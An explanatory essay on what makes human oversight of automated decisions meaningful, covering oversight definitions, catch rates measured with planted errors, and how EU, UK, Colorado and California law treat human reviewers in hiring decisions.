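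They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) distinguishes them. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. Oversight is effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. These are working definitions, not an interpretation of the law, which has its own tests of meaningful review. The EDPS also adopts the four conditions, but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate.

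Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by its results, meaning how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. They add preconditions for those results. To monitor a system, overseers must have access to relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action at that moment. Organisations can record these conditions in a template, which Gaube and colleagues tried out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the work to the other.

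These accounts disagree about whether someone with bad aims can be in control. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war has control over it and is therefore culpable. For Sterz and colleagues, a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour is an ineffective overseer, however much power he has. The first view helps a court decide whom to blame, but an applicant needs an overseer who will correct mistakes. It therefore makes sense to require fitting intentions when distinguishing substantive control from symbolic control.

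### Six questions for any arrangement

Words such as "sufficient", "relevant" and "fitting" leave a good deal to whoever applies these accounts. Together, though, the accounts suggest six plainer questions:

1. Can the person change the outcome?
2. Do they see evidence that the system did not filter?
3. Do they have enough time and skill?
4. Can they disagree without penalty?
5. Can their findings change the system?
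6. Is there measured evidence that they catch errors?

One test is whether the person can change the outcome. This follows from causal power, and the EDPS and Gaube and colleagues ask for much the same. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one. People seem to notice whether they have a real choice. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less causal connection to the crash.

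*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the tracking condition bases control mainly on how well a system's behaviour matches people's reasons, and less on a causal link between a controller and a machine. A car could therefore satisfy it with nobody at the wheel. That may be a good way to design a car, but it doesn't help an applicant whose case an automated system has misread, because she needs to know who can step in.

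The demand for unfiltered evidence goes further than any of the accounts. Sterz and colleagues warn that seeing a risk score before the evidence draws an overseer's attention to whatever fits the score, and Gaube and colleagues list disagreement with a valid outside benchmark as a useful warning sign. But Sterz and colleagues also suggest that software could improve an overseer's knowledge by choosing which outputs she reviews, for instance by setting aside hiring decisions that are obviously fair. This would save her time but make her depend on how the software identifies obviously fair decisions. The stricter demand is worth keeping because people who rely on the same evidence as a machine tend to make the same mistakes.

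Reviewers need both time and skill, and one can't replace the other. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in their own subjects, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as a threat to knowledge and, in extreme cases, to causal power, since a person may miss an override button that appears for a split second. They leave competence out of their definition because it only makes the four conditions easier to meet. Tracing demands less of the reviewer, because the person who understands the system could be its designer.

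The EDPS gives the most support to the question about penalties. Operators may accept an output because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to have been right. In Poland's job centres, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the computer's classifications because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues think that having to report overrides can deter people from making them, but also expect a sense of accountability to make people more attentive. Tracing also depends on someone who accepts that others may blame them. An employer can reconcile these aims by holding the overseer to account for how carefully she judged, whether or not she agreed with the machine.

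Freedom to disagree achieves little if the overseer doesn't want to use it. The EDPS describes field experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

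One test is whether findings from oversight can change the system. Gaube and colleagues' layer of systemic oversight, in which people redesign or retrain a system, supports this test. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also supports it, using the example of an AI agent that handles dozens of a research leader's messages an hour. If she approved each reply, she would lose the benefit of having the agent. The paper proposes that she decide beforehand what rules and limits it must follow and when it must consult her, then inspect what it did and revise the rules.

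Sterz and colleagues ask for less. For a tool that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard an output and report problems to the provider. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, when a person can still prevent harm. One of its examples shows why reporting problems may not be enough. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

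Any definition of control based on results requires measured evidence, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training on over-reliance. An experiment can show whether the overseer notices errors and acts on them, but it costs more, requires specialists and may not carry over to another workplace. They suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. However, a checklist is more dangerous when it gives a clear, reassuring result about an overseer who would miss most errors.

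### The same override rate, with opposite effects

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office tests two reviewers on the same 10,000 applications, of which the machine gets 500 wrong. Each reviewer changes 300 decisions, an override rate of 3%, but one chooses them by studying the files and the other picks them at random.

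| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed | 300 (3%) | 300 (3%) |
| Errors corrected | 270 | 15 |
| Right answers spoiled | 30 | 285 |
| Wrong decisions left | 260 | 770 |
| Catch rate | 54% | 3% |

Compared with approving everything, the careful reviewer nearly halves the errors, while the random one increases them by more than half. Both would satisfy a rule that required reviewers to override at least 3% of outputs.

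The override rate can also change when the reviewer's performance stays the same. Suppose an improved machine makes only 100 errors, and the careful reviewer still catches 54% of errors and wrongly changes the same small share of right answers. She now changes about 85 outputs, so her override rate falls from 3% to less than 1%. A manager might wrongly conclude that she had stopped paying attention. If the machine's error rate fell below about 0.6%, she would introduce more errors than she corrected, even with no decline in her work.

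Asking reviewers how much control they feel they have would not be enough to show whether that control is real, either. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) assesses human control of partly automated cars by combining questionnaires with measurements of how people drive.

### Planting errors

To calculate a catch rate, the office has to know which outputs were wrong. It could recheck decisions, but at an error rate of 5% it would have to recheck about 2,000 to find 100 errors, which would take 400 hours. Planting errors takes less time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes the detection rate for planted errors as one indicator of whether oversight is real. Airport security already uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable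 moments and shows screeners at once whether they spotted them.

The office could take 100 old applications whose correct outcomes it has established, attach wrong recommendations and mix them into the caseworkers' ordinary files. Suppose the caseworkers catch 54. Another 100 planted errors would probably give a slightly different number, so the office needs a margin of error. With a catch rate p from n planted errors, the usual approximation for 95% confidence is:

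p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.54 ± 1.96√(0.54 × 0.46/100) = 0.54 ± 0.098

The catch rate is therefore likely to be between about 44% and 64%. That is enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch nearly everything, but not to tell a 50% catch rate from a 60% one. Planting 400 errors would halve the margin of error. For a single caseworker who saw ten planted errors and caught five, the margin would be about 30 percentage points either way, so the office shouldn't rank its staff on such figures.

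The office should also include old files with correct recommendations, so that a caseworker can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The planted errors should resemble the machine's real errors, because a wrong name on a form is much easier to spot than a missing payslip.

Even a realistic test can make oversight look more effective than it is if every planted error leaves some trace in the file. The most conscientious reviewer could see and fix only 150 of the machine's 500 errors. A reviewer who noticed 54% of those 150 would correct about 81, or 16% of the 500. The 16% is closer to what applicants experience, because the 54% covers only the errors a reviewer could see.

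Reviewers may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. An announced test shows how well they can review, which is probably better than they usually do. If caseworkers spend three minutes on each file in the test week and one minute in other weeks, the office should not trust the result. An unannounced test gives a better picture of ordinary work, provided that reviewers can't recognize the planted files by, for example, last year's dates. The office could tell staff that it plants errors without telling them when.

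Planting errors also makes errors more common, which matters because attention tends to fade when they are rare. Adding 100 errors to a batch that already contains 500 would hardly be noticeable. But if the machine made only ten errors in 10,000, adding 100 would make errors about eleven times as common, and reviewers might become much more alert. An office could use this effect by planting errors all year round, but the measured catch rate would hold only as long as it kept planting them. Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to repeat a test, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

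This method needs a right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so reviewers may disagree about whether an output is an error. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the reasons for two options often don't make either one better, or even make them equally good. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may be in this position. An organisation can't count errors in such choices, but it can randomise the machine's recommendation and see how often people follow it, as Anthropic's researchers did with specialists in causal inference. If decisions mostly follow the randomised recommendations, the person is contributing little, even when every decision is defensible.

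### An overseer who never intervenes

If a system is never wrong and its overseer therefore never intervenes, her oversight is not effective under the EDPS's definition, because it has no impact on outcomes. It is also ineffective under Gaube and colleagues' definition, because she has reduced no harm. According to Sterz and colleagues, she is effective if she would recognise a dangerous output, could stop it and would want to. This seems the better answer, since a lifeguard can do her job well in a summer when nobody gets into difficulty.

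Suppose one overseer of this system reads every file and another signs without reading. Their records are identical, although only the first would catch a mistake. A lack of interventions is therefore not evidence for or against control, but a planted error would soon show which overseer reads the files.

The office cannot know that its system is perfect, so it cannot assume that an overseer who doesn't read the decisions does applicants no harm. If careful checks of 10,000 randomly chosen decisions found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The wolf and husky program also looked faultless as long as nobody showed it a husky in the snow. Even a system that is right under today's rules can become wrong when the rules change. If parliament decided that foster allowances no longer count as income, someone would have to make sure that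 the decisions changed.

Suppose that the system could not go wrong even if the facts or the law changed. It would satisfy the tracking condition, and if some designer or official also met the tracing condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account would give no reason to deny that it was under meaningful human control. A system can therefore be under human control even if its overseer has no way to influence it. An organisation that presented her as the safeguard would then be misleading the public, even if all its decisions were correct.

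Real systems only approach this ideal, and people who oversee very reliable ones are likely to gradually start signing without reading. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for overseers to attend to other things. As a system's record improves, an organisation has more need to plant errors to check whether its overseers are still paying attention.

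### Four arrangements compared

The table applies the six questions to four people. A benefits employee has one minute to approve each recommendation. A manager sees the scores of all the candidates and interviews some of the candidates. A second reader doesn't see the machine's answer but works from a file the machine selected. An auditor sees no individual case but can stop the system.

| | One-minute approver | Manager who interviews | Blind second reader | Auditor |
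|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can change the outcome? | Formally | Yes, for candidates who get an interview | Only if someone has to resolve disagreements | Not for past applicants, but for all later ones |
| Sees unfiltered evidence? | No | Yes, in the interview | No, the machine chose the documents | Only with direct access to records and complaints |
| Has time and skill? | Not the time | Usually | Yes, with the full twelve minutes | Yes, with training in statistics |
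| Can disagree without penalty? | Unlikely with a quota | Depends on who must justify a poor hire | Yes, she doesn't know when she disagrees | Yes, if managers don't control her job |
| Findings can change the system? | No | Rarely | Only if someone studies the disagreements | Yes |
| Can a test measure errors caught? | Yes, with planted errors | Partly, as many choices have no single right answer | Yes, with planted errors | Yes, with faults planted in the data |

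The approver's control looks symbolic, but a test could show otherwise. If she caught 90% of realistic planted errors in a minute each, and rarely changed right answers to wrong ones, the office should believe the result and ask how she does it. Conversely, an arrangement that does well on the other five questions but has a catch rate of 5% gives applicants very little protection. The office can then use the answers to those questions to help find what needs repair.

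The manager's control depends on who gets an interview. Kozlovski describes an imaginary executive, Herbert, who rejects an applicant named April because an accredited hiring system recommended rejecting her. Herbert doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women. Since it gives no reasons, he cannot explain the discrimination, and Kozlovski concludes that he has become a messenger who delivers the system's verdict. An interview would have given him evidence of his own, but April never reached one. A manager in his place has substantive control over which interviewees he chooses, but almost none over the applicants the score removes. He could gain some by interviewing a few low-scoring candidates chosen at random, which would also show him how well the score works.

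The blind second reader doesn't see the machine's recommendation, but she still relies on a file whose contents the machine selected. If the file leaves out an employer's letter explaining an applicant's summer earnings, she and the machine will probably make the same mistake. Giving her access to the complete record would fix this more cheaply than adding a third reader.

The auditor has the most power over the system but the least over any one decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system from a distance in space and time, so on their account she might well be in control. But Baum and colleagues warn that intervening on overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only afterwards.

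An office that employs both the blind reader and the auditor might answer every question well, but the two could still repeat the mistake of the programmers and commanders. The auditor might let a weak machine run because she assumes that readers catch its errors, while the readers relax because she has approved the machine. To prevent that, at least one person has to know the readers' measured catch rate and the machine's error rate, and accept responsibility for the decisions that the readers and the machine produce together.

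## How laws in Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States draw the line

Few laws require an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Most start with the simpler test of whether a person took part in the decision, and the result often determines whether the law applies. An organisation can therefore sometimes avoid legal duties by adding a person to the process.

How much that person has to do varies a good deal from place to place. In a hypothetical case, a hiring manager sees an AI system's score for a candidate, reads her application, interviews her and rejects her. He has the authority to hire her, and his employer keeps no record of how he decides. The interview gives him evidence that the system never had, but seeing the score first may affect what he asks and how he interprets her answers.

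### The European rule on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

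An employer avoids all of this by giving a person a real part in the decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a "token gesture" is not enough. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a machine-made profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

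The hiring manager would very probably pass this test, so Article 22 would not cover the rejection. It would not require the employer to change the scoring system or to keep the score from the manager until after the interview. The rest of the GDPR, including its requirements of fairness and accuracy, would still apply.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by placing a person at the end of a process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a poor score to someone who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe applicants no explanation of the decision, and the lender would be unable to give one. The judgment partly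 answers Mireille Hildebrandt's worry that a person's final decision can shield the inference it rests on.

The case was about credit, so it is uncertain whether it applies to recruitment. If it does, it matters most for candidates the manager never meets. If he interviewed only people who scored above 70, the score would in effect be the decision for everyone else, however carefully he conducted the interviews. For the candidate he did interview, whether her score counted as the decision would depend on how strongly he drew on it, which neither she nor a regulator could easily find out.

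In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on a document about what meaningful human intervention requires in practice. The authority warned that the intervention must not be merely symbolic and that time pressure on assessors can affect the outcome. Such guidance doesn't bind courts, but it would make a one-minute review harder to defend, and it draws attention to the employer's targets as well as the reviewer's formal powers.

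### Duties that remain when a person decides

The EU's AI Act still applies when an employer adds a person to an automated hiring process. It classes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

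The Act therefore requires changes to the pipeline. The maker must also manage the system's risks, examine the quality of its training data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. But none of this separates the manager's judgement from the score. Once the duties apply, his position would satisfy Article 14 without his interviewing anyone, if he understood what the score could and couldn't show and was free to disregard it.

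The Act comes closest to separation in its two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which Laux examined in draft. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. However, both start from the machine's proposed match.

The Act also gives some organisations a reason to have people judge before the model does. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the main duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only improves the result of work that a person has already completed, or looks for unusual patterns in past human decisions. However, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring a job candidate is almost certainly profiling, so the employer would gain nothing under this exemption by having the manager judge first.

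### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make significant decisions by automation alone in most cases, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such a decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest it. The rules apply to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

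A British employer therefore gains less by adding a person than an EU employer does, because it avoids only a set of safeguards, while the EU employer may avoid a prohibition. This weakens the motive for token review, since an organisation that wants to automate can usually do so openly. The hiring manager's involvement would probably count as meaningful, and the employer could leave its scoring system unchanged. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so the standard could rise or fall without a new Act.

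In November 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reported problems in recruitment tools that no interviewer could correct. After auditing the tools' makers and suppliers, it found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from details such as their name, and a manager who sees only a score cannot tell that it rests on such a guess. The office made almost 300 recommendations.

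Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights would go further than the 2025 Act. In September 2026 it called for reviewers of automated decisions to be informed and independent. Crick connects this proposal with the long argument about what a human in the loop can do. The hiring manager is fairly well informed, but he could hardly be an independent reviewer of his own decision to reject a candidate, so a candidate who complained would need a different reviewer. The government does not have to accept the committee's recommendation.

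### Two ways to prove independence in Colorado

Colorado specifies in more detail than the EU or the UK what would show that a person's judgement was independent. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which the governor signed in May 2026, covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies if a system's output "materially influences" the decision, so an employer may still have duties even when a person makes the final choice.

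According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the Act, those duties mostly involve informing people and hearing their objections. The employer must announce that it uses the system, and must explain the system's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone. That person can ask for their data, have factual errors corrected and request "meaningful human review". The system's maker must supply documentation, including instructions for such a review.

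The Act requires much less of the pipeline than the 2024 law it replaced, which never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes that legislators dropped the mandatory risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. An employer can now comply without improving a poor scoring system, as long as it tells rejected candidates about the system and reconsiders their cases when they ask.

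Even these duties do not apply if the employer can show that the score did not materially influence the decision. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two ways of showing this, both set out in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

Under both drafts, the state would presume that a score, ranking or recommendation had influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision was consistent with it, and either the decision-maker had seen it or the employer had used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The drafts differed in how an employer could respond to this presumption.

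| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is too minor to count if | its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental | it was not a substantial factor, for instance because independent information mattered significantly more |
| Evidence that helps the employer | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before the output was available, never viewed it, or decided against it. Alternatively, a documented and consistently applied cut-off settled the matter | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and expertise to act on it |
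| The hiring manager | Would struggle, because he saw the score first | Would probably succeed if he could show what he had reviewed |

Standard 1 rewards structural separation, so it gives employers a good reason to have managers record their verdicts before the software releases the score. A well-equipped reviewer can meet Standard 2 even with the score in view throughout. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, considers Standard 2 easier for employers to satisfy, and therefore easier to use in arguing that a tool falls outside the Act.

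In Anthropic's experiment, causal-inference specialists had, on paper, most of what Standard 2 looks for, yet their choices mostly followed the agent's randomly assigned preferences. An employer could honestly produce evidence that such staff had expertise, authority and access to other information, and still be wrong about whether the machine had influenced them. A verdict recorded beforehand would have been much better evidence, because anyone could compare it with the final choice.

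Standard 1 had weaknesses too. A manager could type "reject" after ten seconds with an application, then open the score, and the employer would have a record of an independent but worthless judgement. The standard could also discourage employers from showing managers advice that would improve their decisions. Evidence that a manager never viewed a score means little if the score had already determined which candidates the manager met. Combining the two standards, by requiring both an early verdict and proof that the person had studied enough to reach it, would have made the rule harder to satisfy with a formality.

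Under either draft, the Act excludes software used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for a person to review. The exclusion makes sense for a translated letter, but it also means that a manager who relied on a machine-written summary of an application would not trigger any presumption, although the summary could influence the decision as much as a score.

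### A score seen is presumed to matter

The department had settled on Standard 2 by October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main passages.

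Under the adopted Rule 6.2, the state presumes that a score about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed the score "before or during the decision-making process". In the passages that Staney quotes, the presumption no longer depends on whether the decision agreed with the score. If that is right, the adopted rule covers more decisions than the drafts did. The draft presumption would not have applied to a manager who hired someone despite a low score, but now the employer would have to offer the mismatch as evidence that the score did not materially influence the decision.

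The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, had the authority to conduct their own review, and knew the subject well enough. August's Standard 2 did not list time, and adding it is an improvement. An insurer whose doctors signed denials as fast as Cigna's reportedly did could not plausibly claim that the doctors had enough time.

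In a Rule 6.3 example very close to the hiring manager's case, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because he saw the scores while he was deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of his review. If he hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption. Staney also quotes Fisher Phillips' later advice that saying "a human made the final call" is not enough by itself.

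The manager in this section's example did the work but left no record of it, so his employer would have difficulty proving that he did it. An easy remedy would be for him to keep dated interview notes and for the employer to log how long he spends on each application. An auditor could also examine these records, although the notes can show only that he considered other evidence, not what he would have decided without the score.

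The rules also treat a decision that departs from the software's output as evidence in the employer's favour. This is reasonable in a single case, since a manager who rejects the software's top-ranked candidate was evidently not just following it. But overrides are a poor general sign of good oversight. An employer could encourage a few to create a record that protects it, possibly at the expense of good candidates.

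### Review in which AI may not assist

If the employer can't rebut the presumption, the rejected candidate can request a human review. Colorado's rules for this review come closer to requiring structural separation than any of the other laws. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in the review, and the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), separated the reviewer from both the machine and the original decision-maker. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. The reviewer also needed expertise in proportion to the stakes, freedom from direction by upper management and protection from retaliation. The draft defined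 a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, and it let the candidate explain her objection and submit new evidence.

The score could still influence the reviewer indirectly. Suppose a second manager, without any software, reads the candidate's application and the first manager's interview notes. The first manager wrote those notes after seeing her score, and he may have recorded her hesitations more fully than her good answers. A fresh interview would avoid this problem. The candidate's own evidence would also avoid it to some extent, which is one reason the right to submit it matters so much.

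The draft treated reconsideration after a correction differently. If the candidate shows that the system used the wrong employment dates, the employer has to repeat the decision-making process with the right ones. This corrects the data, but if the process includes the same scoring model, any error in the model will remain, and she would also need to ask for human review.

The Act grants review only to the extent commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request. After 45 days, the employer may well have given the job to someone else. Review is likely to be more useful in loan-servicing and debt-collection decisions, which the rules also cover, because a company can usually still change the terms of an account.

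### Objections from both sides, and a court order

Business groups objected most strongly to the presumption. Crenshaw argued that it confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. Crenshaw also argued that this would give employers less reason to conduct human review at all. Agreement doesn't prove influence, but an outsider cannot tell whether a manager agreed independently or deferred to the software, and often the manager can't either. The employer controls the records and the order in which managers see information, so it is fair to expect the employer to produce the evidence. The presumption also seems less likely to discourage human review than Crenshaw suggests, since a careful review rebuts it.

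A second complaint concerned sorting. SIFMA (2026), which represents the American securities industry, wanted the rules to say that automatically picking out accounts, applications or transactions for human review does not materially influence the human decision. This would leave a large gap in the rules, because a sorting program can determine which applicants a person sees, as it did in the invented benefits office. SIFMA's position is easier to accept if every sorted case receives an equally good human decision and nobody is worse off while waiting for it.

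Trade groups also compared Colorado's law unfavourably with those of other jurisdictions. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, said Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's, which covers only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, argued in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that Colorado's definitions are also broader than the GDPR's. Both comparisons are accurate, but they count against Colorado only if the other thresholds are set correctly. If any human involvement exempts a system from the rules, an organisation has a reason to supply the least involvement that regulators will accept.

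Crenshaw's objection to the human review rules may be a more serious legal problem. The Act requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and the October draft required more. If a court found that the attorney general had exceeded the statute, the provisions that do most to separate the reviewer from the original decision would be most at risk of being struck down.

Consumer groups thought the drafts were too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation that commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the rules a positive step, but its counsel testified that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The rebuttal provisions give this view some support. An employer that documents its interviews well can keep a biased scoring system without having to give a rejected candidate an explanation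 or a review under the Act, even if the score did sway the manager. Existing discrimination law would still protect her, but she might receive only a general notice that the employer uses such a tool and never learn that it had scored her.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because of a case that the AI company xAI brought in April 2026 against the earlier law. Staney adds that the court order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the attorney general will be able to bring cases, so a rejected job candidate will not be able to enforce her rights under the Act herself. Until 2030, the attorney general's office must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it considers a fix possible. The department has also said that it will concentrate on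 "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, a promise that Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around.

### California's test for human involvement

California's new privacy rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, treat the hiring manager quite differently. They apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision "without human involvement" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Involvement counts if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Smaller businesses are exempt unless they handle a lot of personal data or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing it.

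If the manager understands the score, he meets all three conditions, and his employer owes the candidate nothing under these rules. A business covered by the rules must explain the system in advance and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Even a fully automated hiring tool can be exempt from the opt-out and appeal requirement if the business uses it only to assess how well candidates would perform, and if it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Unlike the test for human involvement, this exception at least depends on how well the tool works.

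In California, a manager's involvement counts only if he studies the system's output, while in Colorado, his having seen it raises the presumption against his employer. Both approaches make some sense, because a manager can't correct output he doesn't understand but can't easily judge independently of it once he has absorbed it. However, California's three conditions set no minimum review time and don't require the other information to be substantial, so a recruiter who glances at a CV beside a score might argue that he has analysed both.

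California also passed a law in 2026 on automated discipline and dismissal, but it covers existing employees and would not help a rejected candidate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill on the same subject that would have required separate evidence. If an employer relied primarily on a system's output to dismiss someone, it would have had to use a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews.

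### When adding a person is the cheapest way out

An invented example shows how the test for human involvement affects what an employer will do. A company receives 1,000 applications and rejects 900. If a law about automated decisions applies and 5% of the rejected candidates ask for an hour-long human review, the reviews will take 45 hours. If the company can avoid the law by having a manager spend one minute on each application, that will take only about 17 hours, so the company will be tempted to do it. The manager will probably catch few mistakes, and the 45 candidates who would have had a proper review will get none.

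Suppose that only a serious reading counts, and that it takes 12 minutes per application. Avoiding the law would then take 200 hours of reading, so the company would do better to admit that its software influences decisions and give 45 people a separate review. A demanding test can therefore produce more real human judgement even if few employers try to pass it. It would not directly help the 855 rejected candidates who never ask for a review, some of whom will have been wrongly rejected, unless the company uses what it learns from the reviews to correct the system.

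The table compares how the laws would treat three managers with different habits. All three see a score at some point, and none uses it to decide whom to interview.

| | Hires the top name on the list, reading nothing else | Sees the score, reads the application and interviews | Records a verdict after the interview, then sees the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably applies | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
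| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably applies | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| Colorado | Applies | Applies unless the employer can prove a real review | The same, but the proof is much stronger |
| California privacy rules | Apply | Do not apply if he understands the score | Do not apply if he understands the score |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the British Act and California's privacy rules all accept an added human reviewer. They differ in how much the reviewer must know and do, but an employer gains nothing under any of them by withholding the score until the manager has reached a judgment. The AI Act requires a better-designed system and a better-supported overseer whether the manager judges before or after seeing the score. It offers one advantage for judging first, but this is not available to an employer that scores candidates.

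Colorado law gives employers a reason to separate reviewers from AI output, but a weaker one than Standard 1 would have given, because an employer can also succeed by showing that a manager who saw the score studied enough other evidence. Among these jurisdictions, only Colorado requires separation for an ordinary decision such as rejecting a job application, through the review in which AI may not assist. That requirement applies only after the harm has occurred and the candidate has asked for a review.
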